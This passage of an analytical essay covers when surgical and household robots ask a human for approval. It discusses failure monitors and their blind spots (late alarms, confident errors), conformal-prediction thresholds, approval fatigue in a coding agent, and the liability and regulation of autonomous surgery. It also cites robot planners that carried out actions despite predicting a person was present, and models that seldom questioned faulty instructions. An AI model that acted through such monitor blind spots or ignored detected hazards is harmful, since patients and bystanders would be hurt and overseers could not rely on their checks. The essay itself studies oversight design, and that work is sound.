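The position threshold was clearly better than the rotation threshold, with the same number of missed failures and half as many false alarms. Whether it was also better than using both depends on how much harm a false alarm does. The paper's cost formula counts every missed failure as one failure and every false alarm as P failures, where P is the chance that the interruption causes a failure elsewhere, for example because another patient needed the surgeon at that moment. The costs are then:

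Position: 2 + 4P

Both: 1 + 9P

The stricter rule does less harm only if 5P is less than 1, which means a false alarm must cause a failure elsewhere less than 20 per cent of the time. P is probably far below that for a surgeon who supervises one robot in one room, but it could be higher for someone who supervises several robots at once. The comparison is fragile because it rests on a difference of one missed failure. The formula also leaves out the time that false alarms waste and the chance that supervisors will start to dismiss requests.

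If the robot had never asked for help, it would have failed 21 of the 40 trials. With the position threshold, 38 of the 40 succeeded, the 95 per cent success rate that the paper reports. But a person finished 23 of those 38 tasks, and the robot completed only 15 by itself. A surgeon who steered the robot throughout might have done at least as well, since the researchers had created the target shapes by steering the same robot by hand.

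The paper also reports that the position threshold still allowed the robot to work autonomously in 15 of the 19 trials in which it would have succeeded alone, or about 78.9 per cent. Those 15 trials are 37.5 per cent of all 40.

### When failures are rare

Nineteen of the 23 requests under the position threshold were warranted, largely because failures were so common. The researchers had deliberately included difficult cases, and a robot that failed half its tasks would never be used on patients.

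Suppose instead that only 1 per cent of actions would fail and that the error rates stayed the same. Out of 10,000 actions, 100 would fail, and the robot would ask for help with about 90 of them. It would also ask for help with about 21 per cent of the 9,900 actions that would have succeeded, or roughly 2,080. Only about one request in 24 would be warranted. With both thresholds, about one request in 50 would be.

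The case for the stricter rule also becomes much weaker. In those 10,000 actions, it would catch about five more failures than the position threshold but raise about 2,600 more false alarms. It would therefore be worth using only if fewer than 0.2 per cent of false alarms caused a failure elsewhere, instead of fewer than 20 per cent.

The error rates might well change in a better robot. Easy, familiar actions would probably trigger fewer false alarms, but the few remaining failures could be subtler and harder to catch. The present miss rate is also uncertain, because two missed failures out of 21 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 30 per cent.

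The thresholds also didn't transfer equally well to new conditions. Without adjustment, the position threshold was right in 18 of 20 trials on beef, compared with 16 of 20 on chicken. But in ten trials of a two-armed task, in which a person steered the other arm, the robot made seven requests based on this threshold, and only one was needed. The rotation threshold, which had been the worse of the two, led to one request in the same task, and it was needed. A hospital would therefore probably have to recalibrate the robot for each kind of task, and would need examples of failure to check how many the robot missed.

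### A dropped needle and a plastic vein

Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, used an ensemble of diffusion policies to push a needle through tissue. These networks start from random noise and refine it step by step into a sequence of movements. The team trained them on about 100 demonstrations generated by a program that could read the needle's exact position from the simulator. If the networks' outputs differed more than they had in normal runs, the system classified the situation as unfamiliar, which would be the signal to return control to the surgeon. The researchers displayed this signal but let the robot continue, so they did not test the handover.

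The ensemble's uncertainty rose sharply when the researchers moved the camera to a poor angle. It often did not rise when they moved the artificial tissue before the needle went in, which was reasonable because the new position looked like an ordinary starting point and the policy could adapt. More worryingly, when the robot dropped the needle at step 8, the system didn't flag the problem until step 30, probably because an instrument or the artificial tissue mostly hid the needle from the camera. Detection might have taken even longer in a single run, since the team based it on the highest uncertainty across 12 runs.

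An ensemble's variance can also be high when several actions are safe, and this can be misread as a lack of knowledge. Empleo and colleagues give the example of an instrument that can pass an obstacle on either side. If some networks steer it left and others right, the variance is high even though both routes are safe. Averaging the two routes, however, could send the instrument straight into the obstacle.

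In *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access*, Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that steers a wire and a catheter through the veins of the brain, along the route doctors use to place an implant that records brain signals. To estimate the chance of failure within the next 20 control steps, they trained a separate network on recorded successes and failures rather than comparing several networks. The system displayed a warning when that estimate reached 50 per cent.

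In 1,000 simulated runs, the predictor gave a warning before 205 of the 206 failures and raised a false alarm in 16 of the 794 successful runs. The researchers then tested the system 20 times in rigid, 3D-printed models of the veins, and the robot reached its target in 14 of them. The estimated risk rose before the failures, but it also often passed the warning threshold in successful runs. On the longer and more winding part of the route, the average estimated risk stayed above 50 per cent for much of the second half of successful runs.

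Robertshaw and colleagues suspect that movement, timing and image-derived positions differed too much between the simulation and the physical model. Timing could matter a lot because one of the predictor's inputs was how much of the run had elapsed. Successful runs took 10 to 13 seconds on average in simulation, but between 85 and 188 seconds in the physical models. The time limits were about one minute and five minutes, respectively. If most of the simulated failures were timeouts, the predictor may partly have learned to associate elapsed time with failure.

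The simulated warnings typically came 2.9 to 3.6 seconds before the failure, barely longer than the 2.8 seconds that drivers at a surgical console needed to make their first control movement after an alarm. The team therefore also programmed the robot to pull the wire back by itself when the estimated risk stayed above 80 per cent for six consecutive steps. They didn't compare this with leaving the wire alone, and they warn that pulling back could prolong the procedure or make the device hit the vessel wall repeatedly.

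Late warnings are a problem outside surgery too. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tested monitors that read signals inside a robot's neural network. On two sets of simulated tasks, at most 38 per cent of the alarms came before the failure began. *ActProbe* (2026) instead tracks the size of the robot's planned movements and how much each plan differs from the last, and raises the alarm before the failure becomes visible.

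### Confident errors

An ensemble measures whether its networks disagree, not whether they are right. If all five have learned the same mistake, the variance is low and the robot carries on. This is most likely when the training data are at fault, because every network learns from the same data. For example, SRT-H was trained on gallbladders with two clearly separate tubes. Five copies of it might all mistake a patient's common bile duct for the tube to clip. A rule to ask when in doubt would do little for human surgeons either, since most of those who cut the wrong duct don't suspect they are doing so.

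Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, measured how often a related monitor misses such errors. Many robots plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few, then plan again. Agia's monitor compares the overlapping parts of successive plans and raises an alarm if they keep changing. It caught eight of ten failures when a robot had to push a chair under a table. But in simulated tasks where the robot mostly failed in a consistent way, for example by stalling or drifting off course, it caught only 44 per cent of failures.

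Adding a second monitor raised the figure to 93 per cent, with a small increase in false alarms. This monitor was a general-purpose AI model that watched the video and assessed whether the robot was making progress. A surgical version could detect that a gallbladder wasn't coming away from the liver, but it would be less likely to flag a neat clip on the wrong duct, because that looks like progress. The model took 14 seconds on average to respond, so a surgical robot would have to wait for it before doing anything irreversible.

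Disagreement between networks is an imperfect sign of failure in general-purpose robots. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal calculations of two networks as they generated a movement. The method raised no alarm in 81 per cent of successful runs, and its overall accuracy implies that it caught about 63 per cent of failures. It did better than methods that react to any unfamiliar image, which raised more false alarms when the scene was new but harmless. Using four networks instead of two improved overall accuracy in physical tests from 73 to 78 per cent, but the robot took about two and a half times as long to choose each movement as with no monitor.

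Engineers can also combine signals. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a monitor that raises an alarm only if the camera image is unfamiliar and the planned actions are unusually scattered. The monitor predicted 91 per cent of failures, with far fewer false alarms than a version that either signal could trigger. The paper recommends that second, more sensitive version where a failure could endanger people, which would include most surgery. But neither version would detect a confident error in a familiar-looking scene.

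A fixed limit on the robot's movement still works when the robot is confident. Empleo and colleagues added software that keeps the needle tip inside an egg-shaped region around the wound, so that a bad prediction can't make the robot tear the needle out of the tissue. They could test the software only on recorded movements because the simulator responded too slowly.

### When asking pays

Whether a robot should ask depends on more than its uncertainty. Let p be the probability that the action will fail, H the harm if it does, r the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and c the cost of asking, including the delay. If the robot acts alone, the expected harm is pH. If it asks, the expected cost is p(1 − r)H + c, because some errors get past the reviewer. Asking therefore pays when:

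p × r × H > c

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simpler version for software agents, in which an action is worth reviewing if the expected harm of leaving it unreviewed exceeds the burden of reviewing it. It adds that errors can spread through later unreviewed actions, so some review can be worthwhile even when no single action would justify it. An error early in a dissection likewise affects the steps that follow.

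A reviewer can also give a bad answer. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a robot that has failed and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person, who answers correctly 80 per cent of the time, unhelpfully 15 per cent and wrongly 5 per cent. With the penalties in its main example, the robot should ask if its own diagnoses are right less than 59 per cent of the time. If the penalty for asking is a third as large, the threshold rises to 82 per cent, and if the penalty is large enough, the robot should never ask.

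In surgery, the harm from an error varies far more than the other terms. Suppose asking takes half a minute and the reviewer catches three out of four errors, close to what volunteers managed when they judged a robot's aim. The harms below are invented for illustration and given in minutes of operating time.

| Action | Harm of an error | Ask if the chance of failure exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A small burn while peeling off the gallbladder | 2 minutes | 33 per cent |
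| A stitch that the surgeon can redo | 5 minutes | 13 per cent |
| Clipping and cutting a bile duct | 10,000 minutes | 1 in 15,000 |

Ten thousand minutes is about a week, which is surely too low a value for an injury that may last a lifetime. Even at that value, the robot would have to establish that its chance of error was below 1 in 15,000 before skipping the question. No published test of an uncertainty estimate comes close to showing that. The calculation therefore supports a fixed trigger for the duct, with the robot asking every time. An uncertainty estimate is more useful for stitches, because only a minority are doubtful enough to justify spending half a minute on a question.

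The rule treats the reviewer's catch rate, r, as constant, but it probably falls if the robot asks too often. If r dropped from 75 to 25 per cent, the threshold for asking about a stitch would rise from 13 to 40 per cent, so by asking needless questions the robot would make some useful ones not worth asking.

Sometimes the robot can look again instead of asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses software agents that can either search for an answer or ask a busy person. In its example, the agent asks immediately if submitting a question is a small burden, but makes up to six failed searches first if the burden is large. A surgical robot could similarly take another picture or move the camera before interrupting the surgeon, if the delay does no harm and the new picture could reveal something.

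If the reviewer can't see the error, r is close to zero and asking achieves almost nothing, however serious the potential harm. A surgeon is in roughly this position if they have only the kidney robot's own drawing of a buried tumour.

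## Who is responsible when an approved step goes wrong?

Requiring a surgeon's approval gives the surgeon a chance to stop a bad action and records who decided to go ahead. The record takes only a button and a time stamp, so an approval can assign responsibility while catching hardly any errors. Suppose the kidney robot's network draws a tumour 5 millimetres from its true position, the surgeon approves a cut that looks safe on the screen, and the needle goes into the tumour. The approval did not protect the patient, but the hospital now has a record that a named surgeon accepted the cut.

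### American rules

The FDA prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical device" to "surgical robot". Its *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* says that such a device is "not actually a robot", because it can't perform surgery without direct human control. That is true of the da Vinci, but it fits less well with the FDA's *Product Classification*, which has an entry for orthopaedic machines that plan surgical movements and then carry them out "under user supervision". Lee and colleagues point out that the FDA's term makes the surgeon entirely responsible for the safety of the procedure. A surgeon who supervises a machine as it mills bone would then be as responsible as one who steers every cut.

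Manufacturers can bring a device to the American market by three main routes. In the 510(k) route, they show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The De Novo route is for devices without a predicate. The FDA classifies the new device by its risk, and later devices can use it as their predicate. Premarket approval, the strictest route, is for high-risk (Class III) devices and takes much more time and money.

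Lee and colleagues counted 49 robots, of which 44 came through the 510(k) route and five through De Novo. The FDA classes all 49 as moderate-risk (Class II) devices. Only 19 had clinical test data, though these included all three robots at level 3.

Lee and colleagues report speculation that robots at levels 4 and 5 would need premarket approval, on the reasoning that the surgeon's review protects patients less as the robot makes more of the decisions. They also warn of "predicate creep", in which each new device differs only a little from the last until a very complex one reaches the market without anyone having tested the whole change. If the surgeon's review helps keep a robot in Class II, manufacturers have a commercial reason to include an approval button whether or not it catches errors.

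A robot that makes its own decisions might also count as practising medicine. The FDA regulates devices but generally doesn't regulate how doctors treat their patients. It could therefore judge whether a clip applier works, but it would have less experience with a machine that decides whether to clip at all. Lee and colleagues think medical societies would have to help evaluate such robots.

Courts have so far mostly treated robots as the surgeon's tools. According to *In the Hands of a Robot*, a medicolegal review, courts expect surgeons to use their own judgement on whatever a robot proposes. The American "learned intermediary" doctrine limits what a patient can recover from a manufacturer that has given adequate information about a device's risks. In principle, a manual that told surgeons to verify the tumour's position could protect the manufacturer even if surgeons had no practical way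 to do so.

### European rules

In the European Union, a surgical robot needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation (2017/745). For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organization called a notified body checks the manufacturer's evidence first. The AI Act (2024/1689), which the EU's legal database lists as in force, adds duties for high-risk AI systems.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also covers automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer, but it sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer has to catch.

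Article 14 does not yet bind any surgical robot. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the high-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Robots already on sale by then must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Article 14 could therefore never apply to a robot that a private hospital buys in 2027.

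The same amendment narrows the definition of a "safety component", one of the things that can make AI high-risk. The new definition excludes AI that only assists users or automates work, so a manufacturer might argue that software for planning stitches falls outside it. That argument may not help much, because AI that is itself a medical device can also count as high-risk. The European Commission can also limit the AI Act's requirements where device law already protects patients equally well. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) notes that the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make device law the primary framework, so the rules may change again before 2028.

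### Whom people blame

*Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (Jamjoom, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest survey on this question. In each of five hypothetical cases, 2,191 people from 78 countries named the party most responsible for harm to a patient.

| What happened | Most common answers |
|---|---|
| A surgeon steering a robot from another country cuts a major blood vessel | Surgeon, 67.6 per cent |
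| A robotic telescope gives the surgeon false information about a blood vessel | Manufacturer, 69.6 per cent |
| A robot misplaces a screw in the spine, although the surgeon programmed it correctly | Manufacturer, 63.4 per cent |
| A robot replaces a hip as planned while a surgeon supervises, but the patient's pain gets worse | Surgeon, 45.6 per cent |
| A robot cannot manage a complication while using a technique it developed itself | Manufacturer, 36.7 per cent; surgeon, 33.4 per cent; hospital, 23.3 per cent |

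Jamjoom and colleagues emphasize the last case, in which a third of people blamed the surgeon although the robot made all the decisions. This slightly overstates the robot's role, because in the text that people read, a surgeon had referred the patient for the operation. Some may have blamed the surgeon for the referral, but referring a patient for a treatment that had done better than the alternatives in clinical trials is a weak reason to hold someone mainly responsible.

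The survey doesn't isolate the effect of autonomy, since the cases also differ in the kind of harm and in whether anything malfunctioned. Participants had to blame a single party. Men, medical workers and highly educated people were overrepresented in the sample, and people in healthcare were somewhat more likely to blame the surgeon. In another survey, *Robotic surgery*, medical professionals were instead more likely than others to blame the manufacturer. Overall, 61.8 per cent of its participants held the manufacturer responsible for a freak malfunction outside the doctor's control.

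Neither survey included a case where a surgeon approves a bad plan. The spinal screw case comes closest, but an investigation had cleared the surgeon's plan, and most people accepted that finding. The best clue about shared mistakes comes from research on cars, cited by Jamjoom and colleagues. When a driver and an automated system shared control and both made an error, people blamed the driver more. A surgeon who approves a robot's mistake is in much the same position as that driver.

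### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails, despite having little control over what happened. The operator protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Step confirmation could easily put a surgeon in this position, because it leaves a clear record of one person's decision just before the harm, while the engineers' decisions about training data and thresholds were made years earlier and involved many people.

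There are still good reasons to hold the surgeon responsible. The surgeon chooses to use the robot on the patient, can refuse a doubtful plan, and is usually the only person in the room with both the knowledge and the authority to stop the operation. If surgeons could blame the robot whenever something went wrong, they would have less reason to check it, and an injured patient might have to pursue a manufacturer abroad for an explanation. *In the Hands of a Robot* already predicts "a lot of finger-pointing" between surgeon, hospital and manufacturer.

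But the threat of blame improves safety only if the surgeon can detect the error. Taking the decision more seriously did not make the volunteers in the mock operating room measurably more accurate. Blaming the surgeon for an error that nobody could have seen on the screen would also reduce the pressure on the manufacturer, which could have improved the picture.

It would be more sensible to divide responsibility by what each party could have prevented. The surgeon would answer for choosing the patient and for errors that a competent person could have seen in the time available. The manufacturer would answer for the accuracy of the picture shown to the surgeon and for the robot doing what the surgeon approved. The hospital would answer for training and for how many robots it expects one surgeon to supervise. *On Healthcare Robots* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2021) recommends universal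 levels of autonomy to make responsibility clearer. These would help a little, but they wouldn't show whether the surgeon could have spotted the error.

### What patients think they are agreeing to

*Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, a 2026 interview study of 50 participants, suggests that patients expect the surgeon to be in the room and want them to stay involved throughout, oversee the decisions and step in if necessary. Of the participants, 56 per cent were highly willing to have semi-autonomous surgery, but only 14 per cent were highly willing if the robot controlled decisions that could leave them disabled.

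Nearly all the participants (98 per cent) needed to know how the team would use the robot before they could decide, and 74 per cent wanted to know its level of autonomy and how the surgeon would deal with a failure. Some compared this to being told that a trainee would take part. The 56 per cent may be too high for patients in general, because the participants came from a single American medical centre, most people the researchers contacted did not take part, and the interviewers began by describing the technology's benefits. These limitations are less likely to explain the wish for an involved surgeon. A patient who agrees to an operation because the surgeon will make the final decisions has been misled if the surgeon can't judge what the robot proposes.

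### ROBODOC in the German courts

About 10,000 patients in Germany had operations with the bone-milling robot ROBODOC between 1994 and 2004 (Caetano da Rosa, *Robodoc*). The manufacturer sold it there while it had no FDA approval to market it in the United States (Caetano, 2008). Press coverage was enthusiastic until patients began to report injuries. KevinMD's *Nobody's safe* (January 2005) quoted a report that a group of German patients was suing the manufacturer over a "defective and dangerous" robot.

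In the leading judgment, *VI ZR 323/04* (2006), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) ruled on a woman's claim against a clinic and its doctors, not the manufacturer. The Frankfurt clinic had used ROBODOC to replace her hip in September 1995. The operation took five and a half hours and the implant fitted exactly, but a nerve was damaged, and she had trouble using her leg and foot from then on. She argued that the doctors had made a mistake and had not informed her properly.

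She lost on the first point because the court accepted that using the robot was not in itself a mistake. Doctors may use a new method if they have responsibly weighed its likely benefits and harms against standard treatment. The court also did not find an error in the operation. An expert had explained that the nerve can stretch when a surgeon fits the new hip socket, and that the surgeon can't always prevent this.

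The court partly agreed with her on the second point. The doctors had told her that the method was new and had explained its known advantages and disadvantages, but the court held that doctors must also tell patients unmistakably that a new method may carry risks nobody knows about yet. Erbsen (2006), in *Aktuelles Urteil des Bundesgerichtshofs*, observes that a general warning has to be enough, since nobody can describe an unknown risk in detail.

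She still received nothing. The doctors had warned her about the harm that occurred, nerve damage, though in connection with conventional surgery. The court reasoned that a patient who knowingly accepts a risk can't base a claim on missing warnings about other risks that never materialized.

The same reasoning could apply to an autonomous gallbladder operation. Surgeons routinely warn patients about bile duct injuries. If a robot cut the wrong duct, a German patient who had received that warning might have no claim for lack of informed consent, even if nobody had mentioned that the robot might carry unknown risks. The patient would have to show that someone made a mistake, and the case would depend largely on how carefully the surgeon had approved the step.

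Regulatory clearance doesn't remove the duty to warn. *Haftung bei Neulandmethode* (2022) discusses a later case about an artificial spinal disc, in which the court held that a treatment can count as a new method even if the device has a CE mark.

### What a record of approvals would have to contain

A time stamp shows only that somebody pressed a button, and surgeons' own reports can be wrong, as many were in Tel Aviv. Reports of harm to regulators are not much better evidence, since the FDA warns that they can be incomplete or inaccurate and often can't establish whether a device caused an injury. A panel at the Hamlyn Symposium, in *The role and risks of AI in the future of surgical robotics*, asked whether audit logs, the scope of a system's testing and expectations about human override should determine fault. To show that a surgeon made an informed decision, a record would need at least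 the following:

| What to keep | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The exact picture and plan on the screen, and the software version | Whether a competent surgeon could have seen the error |
| The sensor data and the robot's own uncertainty, including anything it didn't display | Whether there was a warning sign that the surgeon never saw |
| The alternatives on offer and the time available | Whether the surgeon could realistically have refused |
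| What the surgeon did first, such as changing the view or marking the duct | Whether the surgeon checked independently |
| Movement of the tissue and the robot after the approval | Whether the robot did what the surgeon had approved |
| The surgeon's training and results on test plans with known errors | Whether the hospital had reason to rely on this check |

In the example of the misplaced tumour, the saved picture would matter most. If the drawn tumour plainly didn't match the visible bulge on the kidney, the surgeon should have rejected the plan. If it looked right and the surgeon had no ultrasound to compare it with, the record would suggest that the network was at fault.

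Even a full record can't show what the surgeon was thinking. An approval half a second after the plan appeared is good evidence that nobody checked it, but a surgeon can also look at a plan for a minute and miss the error. A partial record could be worse for the surgeon than no record if it included every click but left out the robot's uncertainty. The manufacturer may be a defendant, so it shouldn't be the only party with access to the record.

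Records also have to last as long as a legal dispute might. In the Frankfurt case, the courts didn't need to decide whether gaps in the documentation shifted the burden of proof to the doctors, because they saw no sign of a mistake. In a case with such signs, a missing log could decide the outcome. The AI Act will require hospitals to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, unless other laws require longer, but the final judgment in the Frankfurt case came almost eleven years after the operation.

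## What can general-purpose robots take from surgery?

A general-purpose robot has to do many different jobs, such as clearing a table or loading a microwave, in places that nobody has prepared for it. Its designers also have to decide when it should stop and ask. They can take several useful lessons from surgery, but most depend on conditions that an ordinary home may not meet.

### How KnowNo decides to ask

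Many of these robots use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to turn an instruction into a series of steps. The model can assign high confidence to a wrong step, so its confidence is a poor guide to when the robot should ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addressed this problem with KnowNo, the first system to apply conformal prediction to robots that plan in language. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a threshold with a known error rate.

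In KnowNo, a language model proposes up to four next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model scores all of them. The software keeps every option that scores above a threshold. If exactly one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

Engineers set the threshold using past cases in which people have marked the correct step. Suppose they have 19 such cases and want the robot to get 80 per cent of new ones right. They list the model's score for the correct step in each case and use the fourth-lowest as the threshold. A new case of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, and only four of those places are below the threshold, so the correct step will pass at least 80 per cent of the time.

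Suppose the threshold is 0.30, a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter, and someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.35, both exceed the threshold and the robot asks which one to use. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", the model might have given it 0.90, and the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

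This guarantee is an average over all instructions. A robot that is right 85 per cent of the time may be wrong the other 15 per cent, and the metal bowl could be among those errors. A much stricter target is possible but impractical. To promise 99.7 per cent, the rate at which surgeons avoid major bile duct injuries, engineers would need at least 333 marked cases. The threshold would then be the lowest score in the collection, so the robot would probably ask about nearly everything.

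Ren and colleagues calibrated KnowNo on 400 cases and tested it on a wheeled robot in an office kitchen, with a target success rate of 85 per cent. The robot asked for help in 67 per cent of the tasks. It chose a correct plan in 87 per cent but completed only 76 per cent, because a correct plan can still fail if, for example, the arm drops the object. Without help, it completed 51 per cent. The guarantee assumes that the robot has identified the objects correctly, that it can physically carry out its plan, and that the person answers truthfully. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes the method as limiting the risk of failure "without verifying individual actions".

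### Robots that turn images into movement

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot arm can carry out every plan. The robot generates ten possible movements and uses a learned simulator to predict the outcome of each. A model that handles images and text then describes the outcomes in words and compares them with the instruction. If one outcome fits, the robot moves. If several fit, it asks what the person meant, and if none fit, it asks the person to guide the arm.

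In a test with a cup and two bins, people had to help with 6 per cent of the robot's steps with this method, compared with 10 per cent when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16 per cent when the robot asked for help because its networks disagreed. The method's guarantee holds only if the descriptions match what would really happen. If the simulator wrongly predicts a firm grip, the robot will choose a bad movement even though the statistics support it.

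Other robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. KnowNo's method is hard to apply to these models because they don't produce a short list of options to score. According to *SAFE* (2025), they succeed at 80 to 90 per cent of the tasks they were trained on but only 30 to 60 per cent of new ones. The paper's detector, also called SAFE, uses signals from inside the robot's network to estimate whether the robot is failing. In simulations of new tasks, it gave a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

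SAFE also uses conformal prediction, but its statistical guarantee limits only false alarms. It doesn't limit missed failures, which a buyer would probably care about more.

In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) show that a guarantee against missed failures can lead a robot to ask for help unnecessarily. They set a conformal threshold so that the robot would catch at least 80 per cent of the steps where it needed help. In familiar conditions it caught 82 per cent, but only about one in three of its requests was necessary. A detector trained on examples of needed and unneeded help caught 78 per cent, and four out of five of its requests were necessary. The conformal guarantee also no longer holds once the objects or their positions differ from those used to set the threshold, which happens every day in a home.

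Without such additions, many robot planners rarely ask. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out, such as fetching a rubber duck that isn't there. The best model held back on 39.0 per cent of them, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a Google model made for robots, on 16.5 per cent. Better prompting raised the Google model's figure to 93.6 per cent. But a robot that refused everything would score 100 per cent on this test, so the improvement doesn't show how often the prompted robot would question a good instruction.

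A robot can recognize a hazard and still fail to respond safely. In a fruit-cutting task in *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), two older models predicted that a person was present and still planned to cut without asking for help in all 100 runs, and a third model did so in 12.

### Sorting actions by whether the robot can undo them

Some newer systems decide when to run checks or ask for approval based on the action instead of the robot's confidence. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, designed one for a rover that repairs equipment on the Moon. They call an action irreversible if the rover can't undo it on its own. For example, removing a module from a live power unit ruins its connector, which a visiting crew could replace but the rover can't. The rover assumes its information is right when it takes reversible actions. Before an irreversible action, it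 has to verify every condition the action depends on. If the action is restricted, it also needs approval from Earth, which takes about five minutes.

In 21,000 simulated trials with accurate sensor readings, the rover never took an irreversible action under false conditions. A rover that always acted on its assumptions did so in 7 per cent of trials. Missions typically took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run, compared with 1.50 times when the rover verified the conditions for every action. Most of the extra time in those slower missions was therefore spent checking actions that the rover could have undone.

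The rover's designers had only two kinds of irreversible action to list. Longer lists are harder to agree on, even for software. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) grades 536 tools used by software agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on a computer) on a five-step scale for how well someone can undo their effects. The agent asks before using a tool graded three or higher, and treats any unknown tool as irreversible. When one author reviewed a sample of 148 grades with AI assistance, only 75 of the new grades matched the originals, and 67 were higher. Waghmare and Sufi also found that undoing an action can cause damage, since restoring an old copy of a file can erase a colleague's later work.

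Physical actions are even harder to undo. *Do-Undo Bench* (2025), a collection of kitchen images, separates easy cases such as opening a drawer and cutting paper. But a failed physical action can change positions, materials and supplies all at once, and *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) notes that it may leave no complete record of what changed. A robot that knocks over a jar of mixed screws, for example, can't restore their earlier arrangement from a saved copy.

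### Users who approve 97 per cent of prompts

The best data on how people respond to frequent requests for approval come from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. By default, it used to ask users before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

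According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accept 97 per cent of these prompts, which could be reasonable because most commands are harmless. To test whether users catch dangerous ones, the company had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

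The testers added very little to the automated check. They caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed, or about 5 per cent, which is well below their overall detection rate.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Still, the decline within a session is consistent with approval becoming a habit. Users treated plans very differently, rejecting 39 per cent of them. Some rejections were probably matters of taste, but people evidently read a plan before answering. The kidney robot's supervisors also rejected about one plan in five.

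### Which acts deserve a question

The clearest lesson from surgery is that a robot should ask for approval before an irreversible act, not before every motion. In a gallbladder removal, it should ask before placing the first clip on the duct. The results from the lunar rover and Claude Code support saving questions for moments like this. The lesson holds if someone can identify the act in advance and the possible harm is serious enough to justify an interruption, which rules out irreversible but harmless acts such as cracking an egg.

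In a home, the same motion can be harmless or do permanent damage, depending on the surroundings. Opening the gripper does no harm when a cup is standing on a table, but it breaks the cup when there is only a tiled floor below. *LEAF* (2026) therefore instructs robots to treat letting go of an object as hard to undo, and to first try a small, reversible test, such as lifting the object partway, and then look again. Such a test can often replace a question to a person, which would take up their attention.

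An approval also has to expire when the scene changes. STAR, for example, suggested a new plan once the bowel had moved 3 millimetres. A general-purpose robot can do the same only if it can detect the changes that would have led the person to answer differently. Someone who has told a robot to clear the table would want it to stop if a child sat down to eat, but not if a spoon moved 3 millimetres.

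*RoboAssist* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible version. Its humanoid robot fetches supplies in simulated operations and tracks its own tasks separately from its estimate of what the surgeon is doing. It may prepare gauze because it predicts that the surgeon will soon finish disinfecting the skin, but it can't hand the gauze over until it sees or hears that the disinfecting is done. If new evidence contradicts an earlier observation, the robot replans only the tasks that depended on that observation. Similarly, a home robot could keep a person's approval for work at the sink after something changed at the table.

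### Speed and the power to stop

A stop button helps only if the robot moves slowly enough for someone to press it in time. The kidney robot cuts at 2 millimetres per second, and operators at a surgical console needed about 2.8 seconds to react to an alarm. In that time, a household robot's hand moving at 25 centimetres per second would travel 70 centimetres. A person could stop the hand within 10 centimetres only if it moved no faster than about 3.6 centimetres per second. At that speed, it would take 28 seconds to cross a one-metre counter.

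No household would put up with that for every movement, so the robot has to slow down for only some of them. Jia and colleagues' robot slows as it approaches a protected area around the surgeon and stops at the edge. After an emergency stop, it stays still until a person releases it.

Moving slowly also doesn't protect people if no one is watching or if stopping is itself dangerous. For example, a robot holding a pan of hot oil above a child should move the pan away before it stops. And the robot can't slow down some harms, such as a dropped glass falling.

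### Evidence the robot didn't produce

The kidney robot's supervisors could catch some errors by comparing the network's drawing of the kidney with the kidney itself. General-purpose robots often lack a second source to check against. Yuan and colleagues' robot, for example, judges its movements by its own predictions. Checking that repeated predictions agree would not catch every error. *RESETTLE* (2026) describes a robot that put butter outside the basket while its proposals remained consistent.

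A robot in a kitchen can often get independent evidence easily. It can show a person the label on a bottle instead of its own description, or weigh a carton to check whether it is empty. But someone still has to read the evidence correctly, as with the X-rays of injured bile ducts.

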